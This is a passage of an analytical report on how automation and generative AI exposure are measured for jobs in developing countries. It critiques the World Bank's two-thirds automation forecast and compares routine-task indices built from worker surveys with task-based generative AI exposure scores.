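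The three-group typology handles farming differently, but no better. The Bank's groups leave out skilled agricultural workers, a class in the international classification of occupations that includes people who farm their own land. But a farmer who becomes a tractor driver enters the routine group as a machine operator. In China, the share of employment in routine occupations rose from 19% to 27% between 2000 and 2010, which the Bank attributes to the mechanisation of agriculture. The number of machine operators in Chinese farming almost doubled while the total number of farm workers fell. A labour-saving technology can therefore increase the number of jobs that the typology classifies as threatened.

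### The adjustment for slow adoption

The Bank also published a lower set of estimates, adjusted for how long poorer countries had taken to adopt earlier technologies. The chart's title mentions both lower wages and slower adoption, but the adjustment includes only the delay. The Bank argues in the accompanying text that firms gain less from automating when labour is cheap. Low pay may be one reason for past delays, so the adjustment could capture some of its effect indirectly. But it doesn't include wages or machine prices, so the estimate would stay the same even if computing became ten times cheaper.

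A delay also doesn't reduce the number of jobs that machines will eventually do. If a country adopts technology 20 years later than the United States, its forecast for 2030 should be lower than the American one, but its forecast for 2050 might match the American forecast for 2030. A forecaster needs a target date to turn a delay into a smaller percentage, and the Bank mentioned only "coming decades".

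The estimated delay also depends on which earlier technology it is based on. In the same report, the Bank found that eight in ten people in the developing world owned a mobile phone, while only 28% had internet access at home. It attributed the rapid spread of phones to their low price and the little literacy they require. AI agents could spread quickly among firms that already have computers and good connections, because these firms can rent agents without building anything. Firms that keep their accounts on paper have much more to do before they can use agents.

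### From "could" to "will"

Some people who repeated the forecast kept its qualifications. *Jobs and Automation* (2017), a chart from the US think tank Brookings, shows the adjusted and unadjusted figures for African countries side by side and explains that slow adoption and low wages would probably delay job losses. Others were less careful. The World Economic Forum (2016) reported in October that automation could threaten 69% of jobs in India, 77% in China and 85% in Ethiopia, which are the unadjusted figures.

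The following April, the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said in prepared remarks to journalists that two-thirds of existing jobs in developing countries "will be wiped out by automation" (Kim, 2017, *Opening Remarks by World Bank Group President Jim Yong Kim*). According to the broadcaster VOA Zimbabwe, he conceded that nobody knew how fast this would happen. But he had presented an estimate of what machines could do as a prediction that employers would use them to replace workers.

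The Bank's report had similarly claimed that, if technology were the only factor, most children then at school in Thailand, Croatia and China could not count on working in an occupation that already existed. This claim rests on the same automation probabilities, which don't show that an occupation will cease to exist. Elsewhere in the chapter, the Bank wrote more cautiously that most developing countries need not worry about large net job losses in the short term, because new tasks appear and firms take time to reorganise.

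### Were routine jobs disappearing?

The Bank did have evidence that routine occupations' share of employment had fallen since 1995, by an average of 0.39 percentage points a year in low- and middle-income countries and 0.59 points in high-income countries. In a blog post, the Bank described this as the first demonstration that labour markets in developing countries were also "hollowing out". It put the total decline in these countries at 7.8 points, which implies 20 years at the average rate, although its data ended around 2012 and covered as little as seven years for some countries.

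The share of jobs that are routine can fall even as the number of routine jobs rises. In another of the Bank's series, routine occupations fell from 50% to 44% of employment in the average low- or middle-income country between 2000 and 2012. If total employment in such a country grew by more than about 14% over those 12 years, or 1.1% a year, the country gained routine jobs. For a school leaver looking for a clerical job, the number of openings matters more than the share.

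In *Are Automation and Trade Polarizing Developing Country Labor Markets, Too?*, also published by the World Bank in 2016, Maloney and Molina used national censuses instead of the Bank's mixture of labour statistics and household surveys. Unlike the Bank, which described a general hollowing-out, they found no polarisation in developing countries on average, though it seemed to be starting in a few. They warned that this might change, since some large producers that relied on cheap labour were making major efforts to automate.

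In a follow-up study, *Is Automation Labor-Displacing in the Developing Countries, Too?*, Maloney and Molina (2020) again used censuses from around the world and looked for both polarisation and job losses from automation. They found both in advanced countries but little sign of either in developing ones. The method detected these effects where economists already knew they existed, so weak data are a less likely explanation for their absence in developing countries.

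Even so, a lack of polarisation doesn't prove that routine jobs are safe. Computers that replace routine labour cause polarisation only where routine jobs are in the middle of the pay range, as they were in the United States. The Bank notes that in many low-income countries, particularly in Africa, clerical and machine-operating jobs are often near the top of the income distribution. If software eliminated half the clerks in such a country, the best-paid part of the workforce would shrink, but the middle might look much the same.

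Comparing routine and non-routine occupations directly is more informative. Gasparini, Brambilla and colleagues (2021) did this in *Routinization and Employment* for Latin America's six largest economies, most of them upper-middle-income. They built their own routine scores from the OECD's PIAAC survey and matched them with about two decades of household surveys covering five million workers. Employment grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks were easier to automate. It grew faster in occupations that had paid better at the start, so the worst-paid jobs did not expand as they had in the United States.

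In Latin America, the old index's routine scores helped to predict which occupations would grow slowly. But the workers most at risk differed from those in the American account. In *Automation and employment in Latin America*, a summary of the research, Brambilla, César and colleagues identify low-skilled, low-paid women in routine jobs as especially vulnerable. A ministry that expected losses mainly among middle-income workers would have overlooked them. The study cannot show whether routine scores would predict slow growth as well in Ethiopia or Nepal, which have far fewer formal jobs for computers to affect.

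*Is There Job Polarization in Developing Economies?* (Martins-Neto, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that polarisation in developing countries was only beginning. It groups the explanations under limited technology adoption, structural change (chiefly workers moving between farming, industry and services), and changes in global value chains, the international networks in which firms divide up production. The paper's 2021 version attributes slow adoption partly to a shortage of educated workers, and notes that rich countries had moved some of their routine, middle-paid jobs to developing countries.

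Offshoring makes the index especially hard to apply to lower-income countries. When a European bank moves data entry to India, India gains the routine jobs that Europe loses. While this continues, a high routine score may identify the occupations that are growing in the receiving country. The Bank considered whether routine work had moved to China, but rejected this as a full explanation because employment was also polarising within Chinese manufacturing and, in most countries with data, within services. It acknowledged that trade, urbanisation and the movement of workers out of farming might matter more than technology in many countries.

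Automation abroad can also affect a country whose own firms don't automate. Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, studied Mexico, an upper-middle-income country that exports heavily to the United States. They estimate that one more robot per thousand US workers, about twice the actual increase between 2004 and 2014, reduces growth in Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. Yet they found no effect on wage employment in the more exposed parts of Mexico. A score based on Mexican workers' tasks would miss the slower export growth, but inferring job losses from that slowdown would also have been wrong.

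Two cases in the Bank's report more closely resemble what office agents might do. When Pakistan's central bank automated its systems, 3,000 of its 12,000 employees became redundant, most of them low-skilled, and the savings funded higher salaries for the remaining staff. When Indonesia's Treasury introduced electronic budgeting, the change affected around 5,000 of the 8,000 employees who had processed payments and managed cash, and the Treasury reassigned them or redefined their jobs. Software took over much of this routine work in both places. A routine-task index could have identified these employees as exposed, but it could not have predicted that Pakistan would cut jobs and Indonesia would redeploy people.

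### Can technical potential be wrong?

Ten years after the forecast, no country in the Bank's chart has lost anything like two-thirds of its jobs to machines, but the Bank estimated only technical potential and gave no date. Most of the employment data in the studies above also come from before the forecast or shortly after it, so they are better evidence about the theory of routine work in developing countries than about the two-thirds figure. Kim's version did predict job losses, and so far it looks badly wrong.

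The defence holds only if the estimate need not provide most of what a labour ministry would want from a forecast. The estimate has no date, so a ministry could not use it to predict when jobs would be lost. It is also a poor guide to how many would be lost, because it leaves out the hiring that follows when cheaper services attract new customers, and any decision by an employer to keep staff.

The ranking of countries is no more useful. Ethiopia came first for technical potential, but the Bank expected more advanced economies to face larger disruption in the near future. It based this on a separate index that combined the adjusted probabilities with workers' computer use. A donor using the two rankings to decide where to fund retraining first would have reached nearly opposite conclusions. For occupations, the probabilities and the typology conflict even on shop assistants.

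The Bank was most accurate about the direction of change, at least for older software. Routine occupations lost employment share in many countries, and evidence from Latin America also shows that they grew more slowly. The Bank's expectations look much less secure for AI agents. It predicted that technology would raise both employment and earnings in non-routine cognitive occupations, and it advised governments to teach advanced cognitive skills. Yet it also wrote that computers might soon do translation, insurance underwriting and medical diagnosis as well as people. It recognized that what counts as routine work could change, but still expected professionals to benefit.

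The Bank softened its message within a few years. Its *World Development Report 2019* concluded that fears of robots taking people's jobs were on balance unfounded, and its 2026 report turned to generative AI. By then, economists had also begun to ask workers in poorer countries what tasks they did at work, instead of assuming that their jobs matched American descriptions.

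## Routine work measured by surveys in 46 countries

Most of the answers came from two surveys. The OECD's PIAAC covers mainly richer countries, while the World Bank's STEP asks similar questions in the towns and cities of low- and middle-income countries such as Ghana, Kenya, Laos and Bolivia. *Technology, Skills, and Globalization* (Lewandowski, Park and colleagues, 2019) pooled the two with a Chinese urban survey that used STEP's questions. The pooled data covered 46 countries at first and 47 after Serbia was added, but only seven of these were low- or lower-middle-income countries at the time.

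### From questionnaire answers to a routine score

The researchers used a handful of questions to give each worker three scores.

| Score | Answers that raise it |
|---|---|
| Non-routine analytical | Often facing problems that take at least 30 minutes of thought; reading news or professional publications at least monthly; doing any programming |
| Non-routine interpersonal | Supervising other workers; giving any presentations |
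| Routine cognitive | Being unable to change the order of one's tasks; filling in forms at least monthly; never giving presentations |

To choose the questions, they tested many combinations and cut-offs, more than 156,000 for the analytical score alone, and looked for those that best matched O*NET's scores for American occupations. The correlation was 0.77 for analytical work and 0.72 for interpersonal work, but only 0.55 for routine work, which matters most for forecasting automation. American data therefore still shape what counts as routine, while the surveys measure how much of it each worker does. For instance, STEP's question on problem-solving gives designing a new dress as an example, so a village tailor can score differently from a factory machinist.

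The worker-level index is

*RTI = ln(routine) − ln((analytical + interpersonal) ÷ 2)*

Lewandowski and colleagues first shift the scores so that all are above zero, and later rescale the index so that 0 is the US average and one unit is one standard deviation among US workers. They leave out manual work, which Autor and Dorn's formula includes, because the surveys shared only one question about it and the answers were not very comparable across countries. The next table shows the formula applied, before rescaling, to three invented clerks.

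| Clerk's work | Routine | Analytical | Interpersonal | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying invoices | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Copying invoices and tracing errors | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Running errands | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

A clerk who runs errands can have the same routine task intensity (RTI) as one who copies invoices, while doing only half as much routine work. Her score is high because she does very little analytical or interpersonal work. Software could take over the copying, but much less of the errand work.

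Workers in the poorest countries of the sample had some of the lowest scores for routine work, along with workers in the Nordic countries, Japan and Austria. Yet average routine task intensity (RTI) in the low- and middle-income countries was 0.45 standard deviations above the American level. Where the poorest countries have a high RTI, it must be mainly because their workers do little non-routine work, rather than because they do a lot of routine work.

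### A different order of occupations

A follow-up paper, *The Global Distribution of Routine and Non-Routine Work* (Lewandowski, Park and Schotte, 2020), estimated the RTI of each broad occupation in a country that is average for the surveyed group.

| Occupation | RTI |
|---|---|
| Managers | −0.65 |
| Professionals | −0.49 |
| Technicians | −0.13 |
| Clerical workers | 0.28 |
| Farmers | 0.47 |
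| Craft workers | 0.52 |
| Sales and service workers | 0.53 |
| Machine operators | 0.87 |
| Labourers, cleaners and others in elementary occupations | 1.08 |

In the surveys, sales and service workers score as more routine than clerks, the reverse of their order in O*NET. Labourers and cleaners score highest because few of them supervise anyone, read professional publications or write code. The scores may describe their jobs fairly, but they seem a poor guide to which workers are at risk from software agents, which can't carry bricks or mop floors.

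The choice between American and local scores matters most in the poorest countries. Lewandowski and colleagues ranked narrower occupations within each country by both sets of scores. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean an identical order, was 0.7 to 0.8 in the richest countries and 0.4 to 0.5 in the poorest.

Street sellers account for some of the disagreement. O*NET gives street selling an extremely low score for routine work, and in the United States the job involves a lot of dealing with people. Bolivia and Ghana have many street sellers, so applying this score there makes clerks, traders and service workers as a group appear to do less routine work than managers and professionals, a pattern the survey answers don't show.

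The disagreement doesn't prove that the surveys are right. *From Ghana to America* (Lo Bello, Sanchez Puerta and Winkler, 2019), which builds its own scores from STEP, points out that the method assumes workers everywhere describe their tasks in the same way. A self-employed trader and a bank clerk may mean different things when they say they are free to decide how to work.

### Why the same job differs between countries

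Managers, professionals, technicians, and sales and service workers do more routine work in poorer countries than people with the same job titles do in richer ones. But Lewandowski and colleagues found no correlation between RTI and national income among clerks. This exception is awkward because an official would probably worry about clerks first.

The researchers then asked which conditions go with a high RTI. They related each worker's RTI to computer use in the worker's industry and country, to education and literacy, to globalisation and to the mix of industries. They measured globalisation mainly by how much of the value of a country's final products comes from abroad, which is high where factories assemble imported parts. To compare the factors, they calculated

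*share of factor k = cov(contribution of k, RTI) ÷ var(RTI)*

The table shows each factor's share of the variance in RTI between countries, as a percentage. A factor's contribution to a country's RTI is its average level there multiplied by its estimated effect. Its share is large if its contribution is high in the countries where RTI is high, and negative if its contribution tends to be high where RTI is low.

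| Workers | Technology | Skills | Globalisation | Industry mix | Total explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.3 | 27.6 | 12.4 | −23.2 | 58.1 |
| Managers, professionals, technicians | 39.6 | 10.5 | 6.5 | −6.5 | 50.1 |
| Clerks, sales and service workers | 29.3 | 4.4 | 7.3 | −17.3 | 23.6 |
| Craft workers, operators, labourers | 24.8 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 33.1 |

Technology has the largest share in every row. Industry mix has a negative share overall partly because some poorer countries have less manufacturing than rich ones, which alone would make their work look less routine. In the published version of the study, Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2022) attribute only about a fifth of the variation to differences in people's occupations. Most of the variation therefore comes from what people do within an occupation, which American scores cannot measure.

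Computer use has a curved relationship with RTI. If *u* is the share of workers in an industry who use a computer, its estimated effect is

*1.67u − 2.21u²*

Raising *u* from 50% to 75%, roughly from China's level to America's, lowers RTI by 0.27, but raising it from 20% to 40% increases RTI by only 0.07. Many industries in the low- and middle-income countries must be in the range where RTI barely changes with *u*, since on average 36% of workers there used computers. When an office gets its first computers, people may just type what they used to write by hand.

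These estimates compare different countries at about the same time, so they don't show what happens to a Kenyan office when it buys computers. Lewandowski and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as causal.

### Scores for countries without surveys

India, Bangladesh and Nigeria were not in the surveys. To include them, Lewandowski, Park and Schotte (2022), in *Global Divergence in the De-routinisation of Jobs*, predicted their scores from national statistics. For each broad occupation they estimated

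*RTI = β₀ + β₁ GDP + β₂ internet + β₃ globalisation + β₄ schooling + γ + ε*

Here GDP is the logarithm of income per person, internet is the share of people online, schooling is the average number of years, γ adjusts for the narrower occupation, and ε is the error. The equation was chosen from seven versions, mainly by leaving out one country at a time and checking how well each version, fitted to the other countries, predicted it. The globalisation term was kept only for craft workers, machine operators and elementary occupations. The equation for farmers is simpler and has no internet term.

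The coefficients help explain why clerks are an exception. Suppose one country has three times the income per person of another, 40 more internet users per 100 people and three more years of schooling. The model predicts the following differences in RTI between them.

| Source of the difference | Clerks | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Internet use | −0.53 | −0.56 |
| Schooling | +0.27 | +0.23 |
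| Income | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Total | About 0 | −0.23 |

Clerks and professionals both do less routine work in countries with more internet use, but for clerks this is offset by schooling and income, which go with more routine work. The result for schooling is surprising, because better-educated individuals do less routine work. An office with few literate employees may give each of them a wider range of jobs. Clerks in the poorest countries of the sample do less routine work than clerks elsewhere. The equation accounts for only about 16% of the variation in clerks' scores, compared with 39% for professionals, so its prediction for Indian clerks is rough.

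Lewandowski and colleagues combined the scores with employment data for 87 countries with over 2.5 billion workers, about three-quarters of the world's total. They left out nine countries poorer than Kenya because the surveys covered no comparable country.

Between 2000 and 2017, average RTI fell steeply in high-income countries but hardly at all in the low- and lower-middle-income group. With American O*NET scores, it appeared to fall at a similar pace everywhere, because those scores exaggerate how much each new professional job lowers RTI in a poor country. For example, if a labourer with an RTI of 1.0 becomes a professional, an American score of −0.8 for professionals implies a fall of 1.8, while the country's own score of −0.2 implies a fall of only 1.2 (these scores are invented).

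As a result, the gap in RTI between the low- and lower-middle-income group and the richest countries grew by about 10% of its initial size. Differences in tasks within the same occupations accounted for about 40% of the gap. Another 11% arose because occupations that were especially routine in poorer countries also employed more people there, and about half came from the mix of occupations alone. The occupational mix played a larger role than in the earlier study, which had excluded farmers.

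In another calculation, the researchers let the tasks within each occupation change over time, and the gap widened by 40%. But they had only one survey of tasks for each country, so they had to assume that as a country gained internet users between 2000 and 2017, its tasks changed in line with the differences between countries in the 2010s. The 10% figure is safer because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

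The researchers also counted jobs in the lowest quarter of the worldwide RTI distribution as non-routine. In 2017, high-income countries had 24% of the workers in the sample but 53% of the non-routine ones. O*NET scores would have put most of the world's non-routine workers in low- and middle-income countries, a result they consider implausible.

### Computer use as a bridge between surveys

PIAAC usually offers a choice of five answers about how often someone does a task, whereas STEP mostly asks for a yes or no, so Lewandowski's team had to choose cut-offs to make the answers comparable. Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2023), in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum*, object that any such choice is arbitrary and may introduce bias. They also note that many people in the poorest countries skipped some STEP questions. But almost everyone answered the questions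 about using a computer at work, which both surveys worded identically, so Caunedo and her co-authors used those to connect the two surveys.

They first combined 21 PIAAC questions into seven task scores, including reading, creative thinking, guiding others, structure and repetition, and controlling machines. For each one they fitted a straight line across broad occupations and countries. The equation for reading is

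*reading = α + β × computer use + ε*

They then inserted STEP's figures for computer use to predict how much people read at work in the STEP countries. For example, if α were 1.5 and β were 2, an occupation in which 30% of workers used computers would get a reading score of 2.1, and one with 80% would get 3.1. (Again, the figures are invented.)

The method assumes that the relationship between computer use and each task is the same in every occupation and at every level of national income. Caunedo and colleagues tested this by letting the slope differ by occupation, and their main results barely changed. When they let the slope vary with national income, the variation was statistically significant but too small to alter the predictions much. The predicted scores also correlated strongly with people's actual answers in the STEP countries, except for manual work.

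These checks support using the method to compare countries. It is harder to use for forecasting, because the seven task scores in a STEP country depend only on computer use. If Ghana's craft workers and labourers used computers equally rarely, they would receive the same score for creative thinking and the same score for repetition. Researchers therefore cannot use the equation to identify an occupation that is routine for reasons unrelated to computers.

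The 2022 working-paper version (Caunedo, Keller and Shin, 2022) gives each occupation its own slope and reports results for 42 countries. Doubling a country's income is associated with 0.32 standard deviations more analytical work, 0.35 more interpersonal work, 0.18 less routine cognitive work and 0.29 less routine manual work. Caunedo, Keller and Shin conclude that the high RTI of developing countries is due at least as much to a lack of non-routine work as to a greater amount of routine work.

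They also separated differences in the tasks within occupations from differences in the mix of occupations. The same occupations clearly involved less analytical and interpersonal work and more routine manual work in poorer countries. They found no statistically significant difference within occupations in routine cognitive work, the kind an office agent is most likely to take over, but poorer countries had more people in occupations that involve a lot of it.

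### How fast routine occupations lost ground

Caunedo's team disagrees with Lewandowski's team about recent trends. Between 2006 and 2015, occupations with many non-routine tasks gained employment relative to routine ones in most countries. Caunedo's team found that the size of this shift was unrelated to a country's income. In most countries, over 90% of the change in occupations happened within industries, so the move from manufacturing to services explains little of it.

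Several differences between the studies could account for this. Lewandowski's team covered more poor countries and a longer period, and they included farmers, whom Caunedo and her co-authors left out. In a low-income country, people leaving farming may well affect the average more than any change in office work. The results also depend on the method. Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2021) reported signs that countries were becoming more alike, but later versions of their paper do not find this.

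Lo Bello and colleagues found that every developing country with a long enough run of data was moving away from routine work when they used their STEP-based scores, but only one was when they used the American O*NET scores. The American scores therefore understated the shift in their study but overstated it in the 87-country study. The studies broadly support the World Bank's earlier finding on the direction of change, but they are too inconsistent for a ministry to judge how fast it has been.

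### Does a high score mean risk or protection?

A survey might find a high RTI among the staff of a provincial tax office, who copy payments into ledgers by hand. This could be a warning, because computers took over such work in richer countries and these employees still have it only because the office has no computers. Lo Bello and colleagues offer some support for this reading, as they found that the spread of information technology preceded slower employment growth in countries with a larger share of routine jobs. The office might also get computers and agents at almost the same time, which could make the change faster than it was in the United States.

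But the lack of computers also protects staff from being replaced by agents. An agent cannot search a paper ledger, and where wages are low, employers take a long time to recover the cost of going digital. On this reading, agents will reach workplaces with a high RTI last, and we should expect the slow decline of routine work in the poorer countries Lewandowski studied.

Both readings can be correct if they apply to different years. The staff may be at risk only after the office goes digital, and an RTI score doesn't show when that will be. Most of the surveys date from 2011 to 2016, so some of the paper-based offices they covered have probably bought computers since.

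The protective reading also fits some occupations much better than others. Lewandowski and colleagues predict the highest RTI for craft workers and machine operators in small economies that specialise in narrow stages of international production, such as Cambodia, Honduras and Vietnam. Their work is routine largely because of their country's place in world trade. Office computers would do little to make it less routine, and language models cannot do its physical tasks, such as running a sewing machine.

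Computers can also lower RTI without anyone losing their job. An office might have ten clerks, six who copy records and have an RTI of 1 and four who answer queries and have an RTI of 0, for an average of 0.6. If the office buys computers and dismisses the six copyists, the average falls to 0. It also falls to 0 if the office keeps all ten and has the copyists answer queries instead. A survey taken afterwards would find the same average RTI in both cases, although six people lost their jobs in only the first. The link between computer use and RTI, the best-supported result in these studies, is therefore not evidence of displacement.

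To find out which reading is right, researchers would need to follow the same offices before and after they install computers, and compare them with similar offices that haven't installed them yet. They should count jobs and hours as well as tasks. If employment falls soon after offices with a high RTI install computers, the score predicted job losses. If the staff move to other work instead, the score mostly described how the office was organised before it had computers.

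Job losses from AI agents within a single country would provide a quicker test. If a lack of computers protects jobs, the first losses should occur in offices that are already computerised, where RTI is often lower. RTI would then rank offices in nearly the reverse of the order in which they lose jobs. Researchers could also report the parts of the index separately, since a high score is more worrying when people fill in forms all day than when they seldom read or supervise.

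The clerks who moved from copying records to answering queries would have been fairly safe from older software. But an LLM agent can also answer queries, and the office now has the digital records the agent needs. The clerks' jobs may therefore be more exposed than before, even though their routine task intensity (RTI) has fallen.

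## Generative AI scores set against the routine-task index

Since 2021, economists have built a second family of indices, which measure how much of an occupation's work language models and similar systems can do. Like RTI, each gives an occupation a single score that a ministry can multiply by a headcount, but the two families can rate the same worker differently. The clerk who now answers queries instead of copying records, for example, may count as safe or at risk depending on which index the ministry uses.

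### An index built from abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans published one of the most widely used of these indices, AI Occupational Exposure, in 2021. They took ten applications of AI, such as language modelling, translation and image recognition, and asked crowd workers how closely each one related to the 52 abilities in O*NET, which include written comprehension and manual dexterity. Adding up the answers gives each ability an exposure, *x*. An occupation's score is the weighted average

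*AIOE = (w₁x₁ + … + w₅₂x₅₂) ÷ (w₁ + … + w₅₂)*

where *w* is high if the occupation needs a lot of that ability. Imagine there were only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 0.9 and manual dexterity with 0.1. A clerk with weights of 4 and 1 would score 0.74, and a machine operator with weights of 1 and 4 would score 0.26. In 2023 the same researchers published a version that uses language modelling alone.

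This index is easy to build because nobody has to judge any tasks, but it is rather coarse. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, found that a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in the ratings for the different applications. The index can therefore hardly distinguish an occupation exposed to image recognition from one exposed to language models.

### An index built from tasks

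Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks directly. For each of the roughly 19,000 tasks in O*NET, they wanted to know whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, without lowering the quality. They used three main labels. E1, direct exposure, means that a chat window is enough. E2 means that the time would halve only once somebody had built additional software around the model. E0 means neither. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with each label, its three scores are

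*α = E1*

*β = E1 + 0.5 × E2*

*ζ = E1 + E2*

An accounts job might have ten tasks. If a chat window would halve the time for three of them and extra software would halve it for another four, then α is 0.3, β is 0.5 and ζ is 0.7. Most later studies use β.

People familiar with the output of OpenAI's models did one set of ratings, and GPT-4 did another. The two sets agreed about 81% of the time on direct exposure, but only 66% of the time when the raters also had to tell E1 from E2. In the human ratings, the average occupation had an α of 0.14, a β of 0.30 and a ζ of 0.46. Interpreters and translators were among the most exposed, with an α of 0.77 and a β of 0.82.

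The ratings have some weaknesses. The human raters mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to, and few had probably done the jobs themselves. Eloundou and colleagues mention that when they ignored the importance of each task, barbers had fairly high exposure, presumably because booking appointments then counted as much as cutting hair. The threshold is also based on time saved by a person who still does the task, so a high β is compatible with both augmentation and automation.

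### The ILO–NASK index

The International Labour Organization (ILO) and NASK, a Polish state research institute, built the index that would be easiest for a labour ministry to use. It follows ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, so a country whose labour force survey uses the same codes doesn't need to convert from American job titles.

Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, started with the Polish national classification, which lists nearly 30,000 tasks. They asked 1,640 people working in Poland to judge how far generative AI could automate tasks from their own occupational group, and collected 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks. Polish and international experts then reviewed a large sample of the ratings over several rounds. An AI model used the human scores to predict scores for the remaining Polish tasks and for the tasks described in ISCO-08.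 The results therefore partly reflect the judgement of workers who know the jobs, but those workers were all in Poland, and the model extended their judgements to the rest of the world.

The index reports the mean and standard deviation of each occupation's task scores, because quite different jobs can have the same mean. One occupation might have five tasks that all score about 0.6. Another might have three that score 0.9, one that scores 0.2 and one that scores 0.1, which also gives a mean of 0.6 but a standard deviation of 0.37. Software could take over three of the second occupation's tasks and still leave two that need a person.

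Gmyrek and colleagues sort exposed occupations into four gradients by the average and variation of their task scores. Occupations in Gradient 4 have high average scores and little variation between tasks. The lower gradients have lower averages and more variation. Gmyrek's *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* also charts two categories below these, minimal exposure and no exposure. Clerical occupations have the highest exposure, but some professional and technical occupations that rely heavily on computers score higher than they did in the ILO's first index in 2023. About a quarter of the world's workers are in an occupation with some exposure, and 3.3% are in Gradient 4.

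### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

The next table compares six occupations. The first RTI column uses the American ratings that Goos and colleagues applied to Europe, and the second uses the survey answers that Lewandowski and colleagues collected. Both columns give the value for each occupation's broad group, in standard deviations. Their zero points differ, so only the order within each column is comparable.

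The figures in points come from *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, revised November 2026). The paper uses three language models to rate the exposure of O*NET tasks to successive generations of AI. Each figure is the rise in an occupation's exposure, on a scale of 0 to 100, between the years before ChatGPT and the arrival of agents.

| Occupation | RTI, American ratings | RTI, worker surveys | Exposure to generative AI |
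|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | 2.24 | 0.28 | High (58.5 points for miscellaneous office support workers) |
| Call-centre agent | 1.41 | 0.28 | High (clerical work is the ILO's most exposed group) |
| Software developer | −0.82 | −0.49 | High (57.1 points) |
| Translator | −0.73 | −0.49 | High (β of 0.82) |
| Machine operator | 0.49 | 0.87 | Low (exposure falls as routine manual work rises) |
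| Street vendor | 0.03 | 1.08 | Uncertain (physical work lowers it, selling may raise it) |

When they use American ratings, generative AI scores and routine-task indices both rate clerks as highly exposed. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* supports this with a different method. It compares what AI systems can do with what occupations require, and finds that AI is closest to matching people in routine information processing, administrative work and tasks that follow written rules.

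Software developers and translators look safe under either version of RTI but highly exposed under the generative AI scores. The reverse is true of machine operators. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job advertisements, finds the most exposure in writing, content creation, digital and analytical work, and the least in manual, physical and routine operational work. A vocational school that followed RTI might replace its sewing-machine course with one in translation, while a school that followed the generative AI scores might do the opposite.

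Street vendors are hard to score because their work is both physical and entrepreneurial. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that scores published since 2021 are lower for physical occupations but higher for investigative, artistic and entrepreneurial ones. A vendor's score depends on which American job researchers think the work resembles, a problem that country-adjusted scores are meant to solve.

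The two kinds of index also differ in the pay of the workers they identify. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) notes that older measures pointed to lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs, while newer ones point to analytical, administrative and managerial work. This contrast is weaker in countries where clerks are near the top of the pay scale, since both kinds of index identify fairly well-paid people there.

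### Why the two kinds of index are only weakly related

Rai compared the indices across 773 US occupations. RTI has a correlation of −0.33 with the Felten index and −0.30 with GPT-4's ratings from the Eloundou study. Occupations with a higher RTI therefore tend to have slightly lower generative AI exposure, but RTI accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in either score. The correlation between the two generative AI scores is 0.86.

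The reason becomes clearer when we separate routine cognitive work, such as bookkeeping, from routine manual work, such as repetitive assembly. Eloundou and colleagues compared their β scores with several earlier measures in a single regression, including a separate score for each kind of routine work. With the other measures held constant, an occupation one standard deviation higher in routine cognitive work has a human-rated β about 0.04 higher, while one that is one standard deviation higher in routine manual work has a β 0.11 lower. An index that combines the two kinds of work therefore hides their opposite relationships with β.

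Autor and Dorn's formula subtracts both manual and abstract work, but only the first subtraction fits what generative AI can do. Subtracting manual work ranks office jobs above physical ones, as the newer scores do. But the formula also ranks programmers below bookkeepers because it subtracts abstract work, even though language models can write both code and ledger entries.

Together, the earlier measures account for 60% to 71% of the variation in β, with wages included in some versions. A forecaster could reproduce much of the newer ranking from old data by keeping the cognitive and manual parts of routine work separate. This might help in a country that has a task survey but no generative AI score of its own.

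Rai goes further and argues that the newer scores mostly measure how cognitive a job is. The Felten scores have a correlation of 0.85 with an index of cognitive abilities and about −0.9 with an index of manual abilities. For the Eloundou scores, the correlations are 0.70 and about −0.8. A ministry might therefore learn almost as much by identifying which workers have desk jobs. But Eloundou and colleagues found that an occupation's exposure rises with the importance of writing and programming and falls with the importance of science and critical thinking. So the tasks do seem to matter within cognitive work, at least in the ratings that people and models gave in 2023.

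### Do scores made for chatbots cover agents?

Eloundou and colleagues rated a chatbot that reads and writes text, and put all tasks that needed connections to other systems under E2. An agent has some of those connections. For example, posting a supplier's invoice to a ledger requires access to the accounting software, so an agent with the right permissions can do it but a chatbot can't. The half weight that β gives E2 tasks is therefore a rough guess at how much of an agent's work to count.

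The scores depend heavily on a guess about how much credit to give tasks that need extra software or image recognition. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) changes only that credit and recounts the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. It then does the same with its own new ratings, for which seven open-weight models, supplied with recent news and research, rated an agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office programs but has no special connection to a company's internal systems.

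| Credit for tasks that need extra software or images | Exposed workers, 2023 ratings | Exposed workers, new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

Even if everyone agrees on what AI can do, the 2023 ratings can give a figure of 5.5 million or 74.1 million, depending on how much credit is given to tasks that need software or images. The range is narrower with the new ratings because the newer models placed only 12% to 24% of tasks in those categories, compared with 41% for GPT-4. Most of the newer models also counted more tasks as directly exposed. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give, because it depends on what the index is for. But a ministry could make a more informed choice if it knew what software local firms use. Nearly full credit may be reasonable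 for an office with cloud accounting, while an office with paper ledgers should get close to zero.

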